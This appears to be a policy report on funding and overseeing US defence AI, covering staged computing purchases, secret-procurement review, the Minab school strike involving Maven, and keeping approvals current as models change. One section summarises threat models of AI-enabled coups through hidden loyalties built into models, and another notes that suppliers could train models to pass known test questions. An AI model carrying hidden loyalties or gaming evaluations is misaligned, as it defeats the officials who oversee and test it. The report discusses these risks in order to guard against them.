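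Oversight can suffer when Congress provides money before seeing a spending plan, as happened with Golden Dome, the US missile defence programme. The 2025 reconciliation law gave it $24.4 billion without specifying how much was for existing programmes and how much for new ones. In January 2026, appropriators from both chambers said they had too little budget information to oversee it. They called for a spending plan within 60 days, measures of cost and performance, and quarterly updates, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Seek Answers on Golden Dome Funds*. The AI Arsenal request would have led to the same problem, since it also asked for the full sum before DOD had published a detailed plan.

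### Did the Senate save the AI money?

On 16 November, the Senate committee released a bill that would move nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation requests into ordinary annual appropriations. MeriTalk lists large munitions contracts, Golden Dome and autonomous systems among the priorities the bill would fund this way. If the $69 billion includes the munitions contracts, it can't also include the full AI request.

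The new multiyear munitions contracts come to $40.6 billion. If that money was part of the shift, at most $28.4 billion was left for everything else, less than the AI Arsenal's $29.5 billion. Golden Dome would receive $9 billion more than DOD had requested in ordinary money, which would reduce the remainder to about $19 billion. The Senate Appropriations Committee could have included a smaller sum for AI computing, but the opening summary of its explanatory statement does not list AI computing among the priorities for extra money, which include munitions, drones, missile defence and shipbuilding. The list is not exhaustive. The Congressional Research Service had earlier listed no money for the AI Arsenal in the House and Senate committee bills it compared.

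The Senate bill is only a proposal, and as of mid-November the committee had not set a date to debate it, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Reconciliation looks even less promising. Reason's *Congress Wants To Keep Funding a Pentagon* reports that House Republicans' text in July allowed up to $60 billion in defence spending, and predicts that most of it would go to the Iran war and to refilling DOD's accounts. The AI request would have taken more than three quarters of that sum.

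Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations panel, has said that Congress is "out of time" for reconciliation, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. Republicans lose their majorities in January. DOD will therefore probably have to ask for the money again, and Congress can then demand a better plan.

### Buying shares in companies

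The same package includes $1 billion for a National Security Investment Fund, which could buy shares in companies working on AI hardware, quantum computing and critical minerals, among other fields. DefenseScoop describes the fund as part of the AI Arsenal money, but the Department of War lists it as a separate request. The confusion may arise because both appear in a budget line called "Major Equipment, OSD", which is an odd place for a fund that buys shares.

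DOD wants the fund to run on investment returns and asset sales after its first year, without further appropriations. That would save taxpayers money if the investments did well, but Congress would lose its yearly chance to refuse funding. If the fund sold a $200 million stake for $300 million, it could put the whole amount into another company without a new vote in Congress.

An efficiency review of a stake in a company should compare it with a loan, a grant or an ordinary contract, and estimate the chance of losing the whole investment. The British official who reviewed the OneWeb investment did part of this work and could not confirm value for money. A policy review has to consider the effects of the state owning part of a company and also buying from it. Suppose DOD owned a tenth of an AI developer. Giving the developer a large contract would raise the value of DOD's shares, and a report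 that the developer's model was unsafe would lower it.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence act would limit a DOD stake to 40% of a company's valuation and cap investments in private companies at $500 million, according to Reason. DOD has already exceeded that sum with a $1 billion investment involving the defence contractor L3Harris that will convert into shares. The limits would reduce DOD's possible losses but not the conflict of interest, because a 5% stake in a developer worth $10 billion would cost $500 million and fall within both.

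DOD could reduce the conflict by separating the officials who manage its shares from those who test products and award contracts. It should also disclose each stake, the rights attached to it and the conditions for selling it. Congress hasn't always wanted to look closely at DOD's investments. In June the House Appropriations Committee rejected an amendment that would have led to an investigation of a $620 million DOD loan to a rare-earths company (Picon, 2026, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*).

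### Civilian computing in the US, Europe and Britain

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's main AI programme for science, by executive order in November 2025. The order requires the department to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI models and automated laboratories. The department had 60 days to identify at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days, until August 2026, to demonstrate a working platform on at least one of them.

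That is a better basis for review than the AI Arsenal request, because outside scientists can judge whether AI has helped solve a particular problem. But the order doesn't make later funding depend on the demonstration or specify what should happen if it fails. The House Appropriations Committee approved a $58.5 billion energy and water bill that would support the department's science and AI initiatives, according to E&E News' *Appropriators add data center language to Energy-Water bill*. The order's annual progress reports go to the president, but Congress could ask for the same reports before it provides the next year's money.

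The Genesis Mission also needs a policy review. The Department of Energy's laboratories study new materials and diseases, but some design nuclear weapons. A platform that helps chemists find better battery materials might also help someone make a better explosive, so its managers have to decide who may use which models and data.

The European Union's experience shows the risk of funding AI without clear measures of success. In 2018 the European Commission set a goal of €20 billion a year in public and private AI investment across the EU over the following decade. In May 2024 the European Court of Auditors, the EU's audit institution, found that the Commission had increased its own spending on AI research but had not attracted much more private money. The targets were vague, the Commission had not updated them since 2018, and it did not systematically track how well its funded projects performed.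 The gap between American and European AI investment more than doubled between 2018 and 2020.

This was mostly an efficiency review. The auditors' findings don't prove that the research was poor, since useful work can take many years to reach the market. But without good records, the Commission couldn't tell slow projects from failed ones.

The sums have since grown. In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion plan for AI "gigafactories", computing sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each. By June it had received 76 expressions of interest, covering sites in 16 countries. These show that many companies and governments want subsidized data centres, but they are much weaker evidence that researchers and businesses would use four or five of them. Before paying for a site, the Commission should obtain commitments from future users and decide how it will measure the results. Otherwise,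 the auditors may find the same problems again at a larger scale.

Britain's experience shows the cost of stopping a project without a rule for when to stop. In October 2023 the government chose Edinburgh as the site for an £800 million supercomputer. A new government shelved the project in August 2024 because its predecessor had not set aside the money. By then the University of Edinburgh had spent £31 million on a building for it. In June 2025 the same government promised up to £750 million for a new supercomputer in Edinburgh. It had stopped the project because of a budget shortage, not because it had found that scientists didn't need the machine, so the project's return within a year isn't surprising.

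Isambard-AI, the Bristol supercomputer, went more smoothly. Its operators first installed a small system with 168 of the main chips. Researchers began using it in 2024, which gave them a chance to adapt their software while construction continued. The full machine, with 5,448 chips, opened in July 2025. The project shows that a government can build in stages and still finish within two years, though one success can't prove that stages always work.

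### A staged review of the AI Arsenal

A government should fund a large AI computing project in stages and decide on each stage only after seeing the results of the last. The review should begin with the project's purpose, so DOD would have to list the main tasks for the AI Arsenal, the agencies that would use it and the uses it rules out. Maintaining aircraft and training a model to find targets may need the same chips but raise very different policy questions. Before DOD builds the "training core" that would let it train its own frontier models, ministers or legislators should decide whether it should train them at all.

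The next choice is between renting, buying and building. Suppose that owning a chip for four years costs $60,000, including its share of the building, staff and electricity, and that renting a similar one costs $3 an hour. That $60,000 would rent a chip for 20,000 of the 35,040 hours in four years, so owning is cheaper only if DOD uses the chip more than 57% of the time.

If secure rental for classified work costs $5 an hour, the figure falls to about 34%. DOD could therefore have good reason to own computers for its steady classified work and rent more when demand is high. To choose well, it needs to know how busy its existing chips are. The comparison should also include the cost of being cut off by a supplier, which isn't part of an hourly price.

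Congress could then release the $29.5 billion as DOD produced evidence. The amounts below are only an illustration.

| Stage | Money released | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | $0.5 billion | A written purpose, with permitted and excluded uses |
| First site | $4 billion | A list of users, data on existing chips, a comparison with renting, and a secure supply of electricity |
| Expansion | $10 billion | Security approval, actual costs near the forecast, and heavy use of the first site by several commands |
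| Remainder | $15 billion | Proof that demand exceeds capacity and that the work has been useful |

Someone outside the office that runs the project should check the evidence. GAO could audit the costs and chip use, while officials with technical expertise examine what users achieved. High use is not enough by itself, because an agency can keep a computer busy with work of little value.

Public funding should carry conditions on access from the start. The government has much more control over machines it owns than over the biological research it funds. DOD could require every agency to register its main uses and get new approval before training a model for surveillance, targeting or cyber attacks. It would also need to protect the models, since a thief who copied a model's weights could run it elsewhere without these limits.

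The location of data centres also matters. Picon reports that the House defence spending bill would require scrutiny of proposed data centres on military bases. Such a review could cover power and water as well as security, because a delay in connecting a site to the grid could leave expensive chips idle.

Finally, DOD should decide in advance what would make it stop the expansion. For example, it could stop if, a year after opening, the first site was used so little that renting would have been cheaper, if costs exceeded the forecast by 25%, or if users repeatedly broke the access rules. Stopping the expansion would not waste the first site, which could keep operating. The reviewers should compare only future costs with future benefits, so that the $4.5 billion already spent does not become a reason to spend another $25 billion.

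### Would stages cost too much?

Suppliers offer better prices to customers who commit to large orders. The Department of War makes this argument about munitions, and has negotiated long-term agreements to lock in prices and give companies enough confidence to expand their factories. The Senate Appropriations Committee dislikes reconciliation but agrees that companies need stable demand. A chipmaker with plenty of other customers may also have little interest in holding a place in its queue for a government that might change its mind.

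These are real costs, but DOD can compare them with the risk of buying too much. Suppose buying in stages made everything after the first site 10% more expensive, so the last two stages cost $27.5 billion instead of $25 billion. If DOD found that it didn't need the last stage, it would avoid spending $16.5 billion. Buying in stages would save money on average if the chance of that was more than about 15%, which is the extra $2.5 billion divided by $16.5 billion. For a new programme with no published list of users, a 15% chance of overbuilding doesn't seem high.

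DOD can also make buying in stages easier for suppliers. It could pay a modest fee for an option to buy more chips later at an agreed price, or promise to cover a supplier's costs if it cancels. It could also publish the tests for each stage, so that companies can judge how likely the next order is. The committee's own advice supports this caution. The committee favours multiyear contracts for suitable programmes but warns DOD against using them where a design is immature or production is unproven.

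Speed is the harder problem, because if a rival country gained a military advantage while DOD waited for a report, the loss from delay could be much larger than 10%. But DOD was slow to obligate its 2025 reconciliation funds, so money alone may not save much time. DOD could prepare several sites while it tested the first, and order the chips later. Buildings and power connections take a long time to arrange, whereas chips lose value as better ones appear. If a crisis came before the sites were ready, DOD could rent secure capacity from the cloud companies it already uses.

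## How can secret purchases be reviewed?

Much of the AI Arsenal would handle classified work, so the user lists, test results and costs that each stage should depend on might never become public. Governments have good reasons to keep some of this secret. An enemy who knew which model sorted a country's satellite images could study it and learn how to hide tanks from it. But secrecy can also conceal high prices, weak tests and uses that no legislator has considered.

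Secret purchases get less outside scrutiny than ordinary ones. In an ordinary purchase, rival companies can read the tender and protest, as Ask Sage did over the $1 ChatGPT offer. But US purchasing rules let an agency limit the bidding if describing its needs openly would endanger national security. Civilian agencies' published lists of AI uses leave out national security systems, broadly those that support intelligence work, military command or weapons. Outside researchers can test a model that anyone can buy, but not a version that runs only on a classified network. Reporters can request contracts under freedom of information law, but the agency can withhold the classified parts.

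Governments usually keep their use of a model more secret than its purchase. DOD named the eight companies that would put AI on its classified networks, but outsiders can't see which decisions the companies' models influence.

### Who can still look

| Reviewer | What it can examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and defence committees in Congress | Secret budgets and programmes | They depend largely on agencies to tell them what exists |
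| Inspectors general | Records and staff inside their own department | The defence secretary can halt some inquiries, and the president can remove an inspector |
| GAO's cleared auditors | Classified programmes, usually at a committee's request | They can't sue for records on activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Government requests to carry out certain kinds of surveillance | It doesn't review purchases and usually hears only from the government |
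| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | The intelligence agencies' spending, policy and administration | Ministers can withhold information, and the Prime Minister can remove passages from its reports |

US law requires intelligence agencies to keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". DOD has a more precise duty for its most secret work, known as special access programmes. It must notify the defence committees and then wait 30 days before starting a new programme, but it would not necessarily have to wait again before adding a new AI model to an existing programme.

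Inspectors general are closer to the evidence but easier to stop. The defence secretary can block an inquiry by DOD's inspector general on national security grounds, though the inspector general must then tell Congress. In January 2025 President Trump removed that inspector general and more than a dozen others without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires.

The surveillance court can question how an agency will handle the messages it collects. If the agency instead uses a model to search records it has bought from a data broker, a judge may never review the search.

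Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, which has nine members from both houses of Parliament, can read secret papers but normally cannot examine an operation that is still under way. It mainly oversees intelligence, so a targeting model for an army brigade would probably fall to the Defence Committee, which does not have the same access to secrets. In Germany, a small group of Bundestag members approves the intelligence services' budgets in closed meetings, which shows that a legislature can vote on secret spending before it happens.

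### Who receives the reports

All these reviewers need someone to tell them what to look for. An agency head who keeps working with a company that NSPM-11 would otherwise exclude must personally report the exception in writing within 30 days to the president's national security adviser and science and technology adviser. The White House did not require agency heads to tell Congress about the exception.

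Congress has good reason to want these letters, because an exception shows that an agency depends on a company the government considers unreliable. Breaking Defense cites the National Security Agency's use of Claude Mythos as an example of what NSPM-11 allows through a waiver. A committee that received the letter could ask why no other model would do and what would happen if the agency lost access. The intelligence committees could use their general right to information, but only if they knew to ask. Sending the committees a copy of the letter would take almost no work, since the agency head has already written it.

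Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) points out that NSPM-11 sets up no dedicated oversight mechanism or reporting duty to enforce its bans on censorship and unlawful surveillance. Older rules on reporting unlawful intelligence activities still apply, but they would not clearly cover lawful surveillance on a very large scale.

NSPM-11 also ordered two documents that were due by 3 September. The first is a policy for governing AI in national security systems, which must include reporting requirements and resemble the civilian rules where appropriate. This policy could lead agencies to keep a secret list of their AI uses that cleared reviewers could read. The second is a classified annex. The public can't know whether the annex tightens or loosens the rules, and legislators may also have difficulty getting access to it. President Trump signed a secret memorandum on offensive cyber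 operations in 2018, and the White House let members of Congress read it only in 2020, after they had included the demand in a defence act.

An audit can be withheld from the public even if it contains no classified information. In July 2026, for the first time in more than 20 years, DOD barred the release of GAO's annual report on the F-35 fighter jet, a $1.6 trillion programme. Only the report's title is public. Bloomberg's *Pentagon blocks review of F-35 project for first time* (2026) explains that DOD had found "Controlled Unclassified Information" in the report, a label for material that is sensitive but not classified, such as technical data or trade secrets.

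Congress's four defence committees still received the F-35 report, but other governments may have lost access to it. Britain flies the F-35 but had not seen the report by September (Allison, 2026, *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report*). Canada's defence department, which plans to buy the jet, refused to say whether it had received a copy (Pugliese, 2026, *Reports outline litany of F-35 problems, but is RCAF paying attention?*).

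The F-35 case matters for AI because a vendor's prices, test results and technical documents could easily be given the same label. GAO's study of 13 AI purchases would have been much less useful if only four committees had read it. Congress could require DOD to mark the sensitive passages within 30 days and let GAO publish the rest.

### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The most detailed account so far is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation that relies largely on unnamed officials involved in DOD's inquiry.

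Some facts don't depend on those officials. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that it was walled off from the base by 2017 and had painted walls and play markings by 2018. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that analysts identified missile fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran doesn't have. By early March, a preliminary military inquiry had found that US forces were probably responsible, according to Stewart and Ali (2026) in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

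The evidence about AI comes mainly from the unnamed officials, who told Bloomberg that the military still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes there in 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The old entry went into Maven Smart System, software from the company Palantir that combines more than 150 kinds of data for commanders. Its output listed the school as a recommended target for the first day.

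Staff used to spend hours preparing such target lists, but with Maven much of the work took minutes. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the attack, expected Maven to warn them about old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why.

DOD had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the school. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift would have had 43 seconds for each. Ten people splitting them would have had about seven minutes for each, which may not have been enough.

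The software's share of the blame is disputed. Palantir says it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. This is compatible with the officials' account, because software can work as its contract describes while users trust it to do something else.

After the strike, Palantir added a tool that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some. DOD might have had this tool before the war if it had asked for it. GAO had found that the Maven programme began without well-defined requirements, and a requirement to warn users about old intelligence would have been sensible.

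The public also doesn't know whether a frontier model contributed. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, but the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web. A supplier that doesn't know what part its model played can't correct the model or warn other customers.

The strike's legality is also contested. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that it was a war crime, because the US had not done everything feasible to verify the target. The finding is not binding (Hindustan Times, *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*). *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026) reports that the mission also found that Iran may have committed crimes. A White House spokeswoman responded that only Iran had committed war crimes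 in the conflict.

DOD began its full inquiry in March and had not published the findings by early December. In July, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that military leaders had held off ordering an intelligence review that is normally part of such an inquiry. Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months, while DOD said the investigation was continuing. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Hegseth, the defence secretary, told some staff they intended to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest.

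The House's draft defence bill would require DOD to send the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. But DOD decides when the report is complete, so it could postpone the deadline by keeping the inquiry open. A deadline counted from the date of the strike would be harder to avoid. If Congress had set it at 180 days, DOD would have had to report by 27 August.

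### Fewer people who can refuse

The public knows about Maven's part in Minab because people inside DOD talked. Staff can also go to legislators. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that in November an army major who had survived an Iranian drone attack in Kuwait sent both armed services committees a complaint alleging that commanders had ignored warnings. If AI does more of the work, fewer people will know enough to complain.

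*Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from the research organization Forethought, argues that the need for a large bureaucracy has always limited a government's power. Leaders need many people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse, delay, resign or tell a journalist. If a secret programme to profile citizens needs 500 analysts, any of them can object. If five officials can do the same work with an AI model, it is much less likely that someone will speak out.

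Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop the most extreme version of this concern in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report. They argue that someone seizing power has usually needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that advanced AI could replace them. They describe three ways this could happen:

- A head of government could deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to one person and not to the law.
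- Someone could secretly build such a loyalty into systems that appear to serve the state.
- A small group could keep the strongest AI for itself and use it for planning, persuasion or cyber attacks.

They propose that government contracts require developers to make models that won't help with a coup, and that independent teams check the models for hidden loyalties. Government AI should not serve partisan interests. The armed forces should buy from several suppliers, and no one person should control enough military AI to take over the state.

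This argument relies on predictions about future systems, since nobody has carried out a coup with AI. Armies still need people to load weapons, guard buildings and arrest opponents. Human staff are also an imperfect check, because soldiers and officials have taken part in many coups. A model that reliably followed the law might refuse an illegal order that a frightened junior officer would obey.

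A harder military objection is that an enemy might trick a model that can refuse orders into refusing a lawful one during an attack. The model's supplier would also influence what it refused, which is why DOD fell out with Anthropic. Governments could reduce this risk by testing refusals beforehand and sending doubtful orders to a second officer or a military lawyer. But a second officer who answers to the same leader adds little protection if that leader is breaking the law.

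The proposals would be useful even if a coup is unlikely. Officials could also use AI to search tax records for an excuse to prosecute their opponents, which would take far less advanced technology than a coup and might never become public. Independent tests and a ban on partisan use would help prevent this too. Governments should adopt these two measures first and put the strictest limits on systems that can use force or investigate people without much human help.

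### Which remedies are worth the risk?

| Remedy | What it would add | Security case against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared technical staff | Someone who can judge whether the tests and warnings were good enough | Every extra person with access could leak secrets or become a target for spies |
| Notice within fixed days | Legislators learn of a purchase, exception or new use while they can still change it | A leak could expose a capability during an operation |
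| Usage logs open to inspectors | Evidence of who used the model, for what and with what result | A thief who copied the logs could learn targets and sources |
| Several suppliers | Less dependence on one company, and a second model to check the first | More companies need access to secret systems |
| Delayed publication | Outsiders can eventually test the official account | Old documents can still reveal how a force plans and fights |

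Cleared technical staff should come first, because notices and logs are of little use to people who can't interpret them. Clearing a few more people adds little risk compared with the access suppliers already have. The Los Angeles Times reports that several former senior military officials now work for Palantir, some with high-level clearances inside Central Command's headquarters. If DOD can clear a supplier's staff to keep the software running, Congress can reasonably ask it to clear two congressional engineers to examine that software.

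Notice before a purchase is safer than notice before an operation, because a committee can learn that DOD intends to buy a targeting model without learning where DOD will use it. DOD must already notify Congress and wait 30 days before starting a special access programme, so it can give such notice even for its most secret work. Congress could extend the rule to any secret AI system that selects targets, breaks into computers or profiles people in bulk, including a new system inside an old programme. In an emergency, DOD could begin at once and send the notice within a few days, still sooner than the 30 days it is allowed after waiving a weapons review under section 1061.

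Usage logs would have helped most in the Minab case. A log could show the date of the intelligence behind each target, what Maven displayed, who approved the strike and how long they spent on it. Inspectors could then tell whether Maven failed to give a required warning, staff ignored one, or DOD had never asked for one.

The logs would be valuable to an enemy, so they should stay on the classified network and inspectors should read them there. Someone outside the unit that uses the model should control the logs, so that people under investigation can't delete the evidence.

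Inspectors could not read everything. Suppose a unit uses a model 10,000 times and an inspector checks 200 uses at random. If 1% of the uses are improper, the inspector has an 87% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1% are improper, the chance falls to 18%. Random checks are therefore good at finding repeated misuse but could easily miss a single terrible decision, so inspectors should also examine every use that led to civilian deaths or targeted a politician, journalist or judge.

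The case for having several suppliers is mixed. A second model might have flagged the outdated entry for Minab, but if both models had used the same database, they could have made the same mistake. Having several suppliers also won't stop a leader who controls all the models. For highly secret work, two well-checked suppliers may be safer than five that each need access to the network.

DOD has shown that it can prepare a version of a sensitive inquiry for outsiders. The Army has not published its heavily redacted, nearly 400-page report on the drone attack that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on the second day of the war, but officers briefed the soldiers' families in November. The families of the children in Minab have not received a comparable account.

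A law on delayed publication should set the release date in advance and let an agency extend it only for named passages, with written reasons that the cleared committees can read. An agency could usually publish some facts immediately without helping an enemy defeat the system: the supplier, the contract's approximate value, the general type of use and whether an independent tester had approved the system.

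## How can review keep pace with models that change every few months?

An independent tester can vouch only for the version of a model they tested. Senior officials at VA told GAO that a contract under the general purchasing rules can take two years to award, with up to a year for approval alone. Developers release new frontier models many times a year. If a supplier releases a major model every four months, the model it offers at the end of a two-year purchase will be six releases newer than the one the agency first looked at.

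VA's leaders said that awarding a contract can take two years, though that is not a measured average, and an order from a GSA catalogue is usually much faster. But officials at all five agencies in GAO's study said that traditional timetables are poorly suited to AI. Officials on the Army's Project Linchpin, which builds shared AI infrastructure, described the usual approach as developing a system for five years and then maintaining it. The same supplier would release 15 models in those five years.

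### What the delay costs

Suppose the cost of reaching a given score on an AI test falls 13-fold a year. The table applies that rate to a hypothetical department that starts a purchase when a good enough model would cost $1 million a year to run.

| Months since the start | How many times cheaper the same score is | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| 6 | 3.6 | $277,000 |
| 12 | 13 | $77,000 |
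| 18 | 47 | $21,000 |
| 24 | 169 | $5,900 |

The department shouldn't expect its bill to fall like this. The table shows the cost of a fixed score, but agencies often want a higher score, and new versions are often more expensive. Greater use of AI agents could also raise the bill even as each token gets cheaper. The real rate could also be much slower than 13-fold. A contract with a fixed price doesn't get cheaper until someone renegotiates it.

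The calculation is therefore more useful for writing contracts than for planning budgets. An agency that specifies a level of performance in a contract can switch to a cheaper model when one appears. If it instead names one model and fixes the price for four years, it will probably overpay for most of that period.

Testing doesn't seem to be the main cause of the delay. VA's leaders blamed market research and contract approval. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a paper for the America First Policy Institute, Mahmood (2026) blames the way DOD divides its budget. Research, procurement and maintenance have separate accounts, but a software company does all three at once. Purchases often wait for months, or collapse, because they seem to need money from every account.

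Section 1511 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a May 2026 draft, would let DOD use any of its main accounts for software at any stage. Changes like this could save a lot of time without removing any tests.

### Faster ways to buy

In an approved supplier pool, the government vets several companies and agrees on terms with them in advance, so an agency can order without renegotiating everything. DOD did this when it set up Tradewinds, its marketplace for new technology, by signing agreements with multiple vendors. A pool also makes it easier to replace a supplier. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes NSPM-11's requirement for several rival suppliers as a hedge against any one becoming a choke point.

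A pool's weakness is that every buyer is bound by its terms, as FEMA was when it couldn't require testing after award. Terms also go out of date, as VA officials found with their department's standard security language for AI. Whoever runs a pool should revise its terms at least once a year and let each agency add its own tests.

Shorter contracts let agencies regularly reconsider their choice of vendor. A senior GSA official compared today's AI companies to the search engines of the early 2000s and warned agencies not to commit to the next AltaVista or Ask Jeeves. A contract can also let the agency leave early for a stated reason. OMB's M-26-04, on accurate and neutral AI, tells agencies to include terms that support ending a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a breach, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*.

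But a short contract only helps if somebody uses the renewal date to check the product. FEMA kept the vendor of its damage-assessment software for another 12 months without having recorded the errors its staff had noticed. Short contracts also mean more paperwork and perhaps smaller discounts. They suit office tools better than a model built into a weapon, because replacing that model every year would be expensive. Maven's officials plan their work in 90-day periods, which gives them chances to change course within a longer programme.

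### Finding out that the product has changed

Under NSPM-11, national security agencies must not let suppliers materially change a system without approval. The contract needs to define "materially", or the supplier will decide what counts. A new model counts, but a supplier can also change a product's behaviour by editing the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with each request) or adjusting a filter that blocks certain answers.

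M-26-04 covers some of these less visible changes. A vendor that sells a product based on another company's model may have to disclose the system prompts, filters and other controls it has added. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that DOD sent its buyers guidance on the memorandum in October. According to The Vanguard USA, the guidance acknowledges that what a contractor can disclose depends on its place in the supply chain. A reseller may learn about a change only after the developer has made it.

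M-26-04 is also about accuracy and political neutrality, so a vendor could comply without mentioning that its model had become much better at hacking. A bipartisan Senate bill from October might help fill that gap. It would direct DOD to create reporting requirements for large AI contractors and is aimed at commercial frontier models the department already uses (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

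If every change requires prior approval, a supplier that discovers a security hole could have to wait three weeks to close it. The contract could let the supplier make urgent repairs immediately, as long as it tells the agency the same day and keeps the previous version available.

Once an agency knows about a change, it can repeat its tests and compare the results, as GSA does for USAi. The tests become less useful if suppliers learn the questions, since a developer could train a model to pass them. Agencies should keep some questions secret and replace some every year.

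Reviewers should compare each version of a model with the last one they fully evaluated, as well as the one immediately before it. If ten updates each make a model 3% better at breaking into computers, it becomes 34% better in total, though no single update would have looked important.

A product can become less reliable without any update, which GAO calls "model drift". Moving it to a new setting can also cause errors. For example, FEMA officials expected their damage-assessment software to make mistakes in regions that looked different from its training images. Agencies therefore need to check a sample of the product's real work even when the supplier reports no changes.

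### When an approval should end

A review trigger is an event that reopens an earlier approval. Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's draft has a useful list of them. DOD would have to write procedures for "material changes to software, models, data, or operational context", both for autonomous weapons and for AI that influences decisions about using force. An army unit starting to use a planning tool to choose targets could count as a change of operational context.

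But the draft calls for procedures for "rapidly fielding" a system after such a change, so DOD could comply with a quick procedure that avoids the difficult questions. It also requires periodic re-evaluation of approved systems, but lets DOD set the timetable.

The draft's incident-reporting programme has a better trigger. It would count an event as an incident if an AI system behaved in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant harm, even if nobody was hurt. After certain incidents, DOD would have to write a plan to correct the problem and, before continuing to use the system, confirm that staff had carried out the plan.

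Triggers fail when nobody notices the event, or when the people who notice want to keep using the product. An expiry date helps because the approval lapses unless someone renews it. NSPM-11's one-year limit on waivers works this way. M-26-04 uses contract renewals similarly. Under that memorandum, agencies should, where practicable, add its terms to an existing contract before extending it.

Expiry dates can also produce careless renewals. If 50 approvals end in the same month, reviewers will have little time for any of them, so agencies should spread the dates across the year. Agencies also need to decide what happens when a review is late. Switching off a tool that a hospital relies on could do more harm than letting the review run late. For most civilian systems, it would be safer to let current users keep the approved version for another 60 days, while blocking new users, new uses and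 all updates except security fixes.

### Deadlines for the rule-makers

The rules need updating too. NSPM-11 orders the heads of national security agencies to review their AI guidance every year, but a supplier can release several models in that time. The annual deadline also only works if agencies meet it. DOD's revision of its directive on autonomous weapons was due in September, and there is still no public sign of it.

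NSPM-11's 120-day purchasing review was meant to close the gap between what the public can use and what national security staff can use. It was due by 3 October, but it too had no published result by early December. DOD issued guidance in October, after the deadline, but that guidance carries out the neutrality rules, not NSPM-11.

NSPM-11 set the same 120-day deadline for standard methods of testing national security AI, including methods for checking highly secure systems after deployment. Officials must send the methods to the White House for review before publishing any. Agencies should adopt the purchasing and testing changes together. Otherwise, models will reach their staff faster while evaluators are still working out how to test them.

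Legislators can keep up better if departments must brief them on fixed dates. Basumallik and colleagues note that section 1533 of the 2026 defence act requires DOD to brief the defence committees within 30 days of reaching each major milestone. This works well when DOD is on time, but a late milestone could delay the briefing.

The House draft's section on software budgets has a better model. DOD would have to send Congress a progress report and its latest working draft after 180 days, then every 90 days until it finished the new rules. If it missed the final deadline, it would have to explain why. Congress could require the same for AI testing standards, but reports can't force a department to act, and writing them may take time from the people who should be finishing the standards.

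### The proposal to deploy models within 30 days

Section 1512 of the House committee's draft would create an "Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework" aimed at letting DOD put new AI systems on its shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. The framework would cover platforms that serve several parts of the department, but not software for a single weapon or mission.

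DOD would standardize its security reviews and reuse documents from earlier approvals. It would also keep a register of each system's versions, performance and security status. The register could be the most valuable part, because DOD could use it to find every platform still running a version with a known fault. Reusing documents is riskier, since a report on an earlier model may not describe the one DOD is about to install.

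The draft preserves DOD's existing testing requirements, but its measures of success all concern time. The department would record how long it takes to evaluate, authorize, deploy and update AI systems, and report to Congress every year on its progress towards the 30-day objective. An official who rejected a dangerous model after 40 days would look worse than one who approved it after 20. Congress should also ask how many models DOD rejected or restricted, and how many serious faults its staff found after deployment.

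Testers could start before the 30 days begin. DOD's reviewers could do much of their work before the public release if they received the results of the voluntary pre-release testing under the June order on frontier AI.

The committee approved its bill, including the framework, on 4 June by 44 votes to 12, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. Congress has not passed the final act, and it isn't yet clear whether the framework will be in it. In early December, people familiar with the negotiations expected congressional leaders to release the act's text within days, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

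### One system over 24 months

The hypothetical flaw-finding agent, which a government buys to defend its own networks, shows how these remedies could work together. The schedule uses three kinds of review:

- A light check repeats a fixed set of tests, looks briefly for new dangerous abilities and compares the supplier's notice with the contract.
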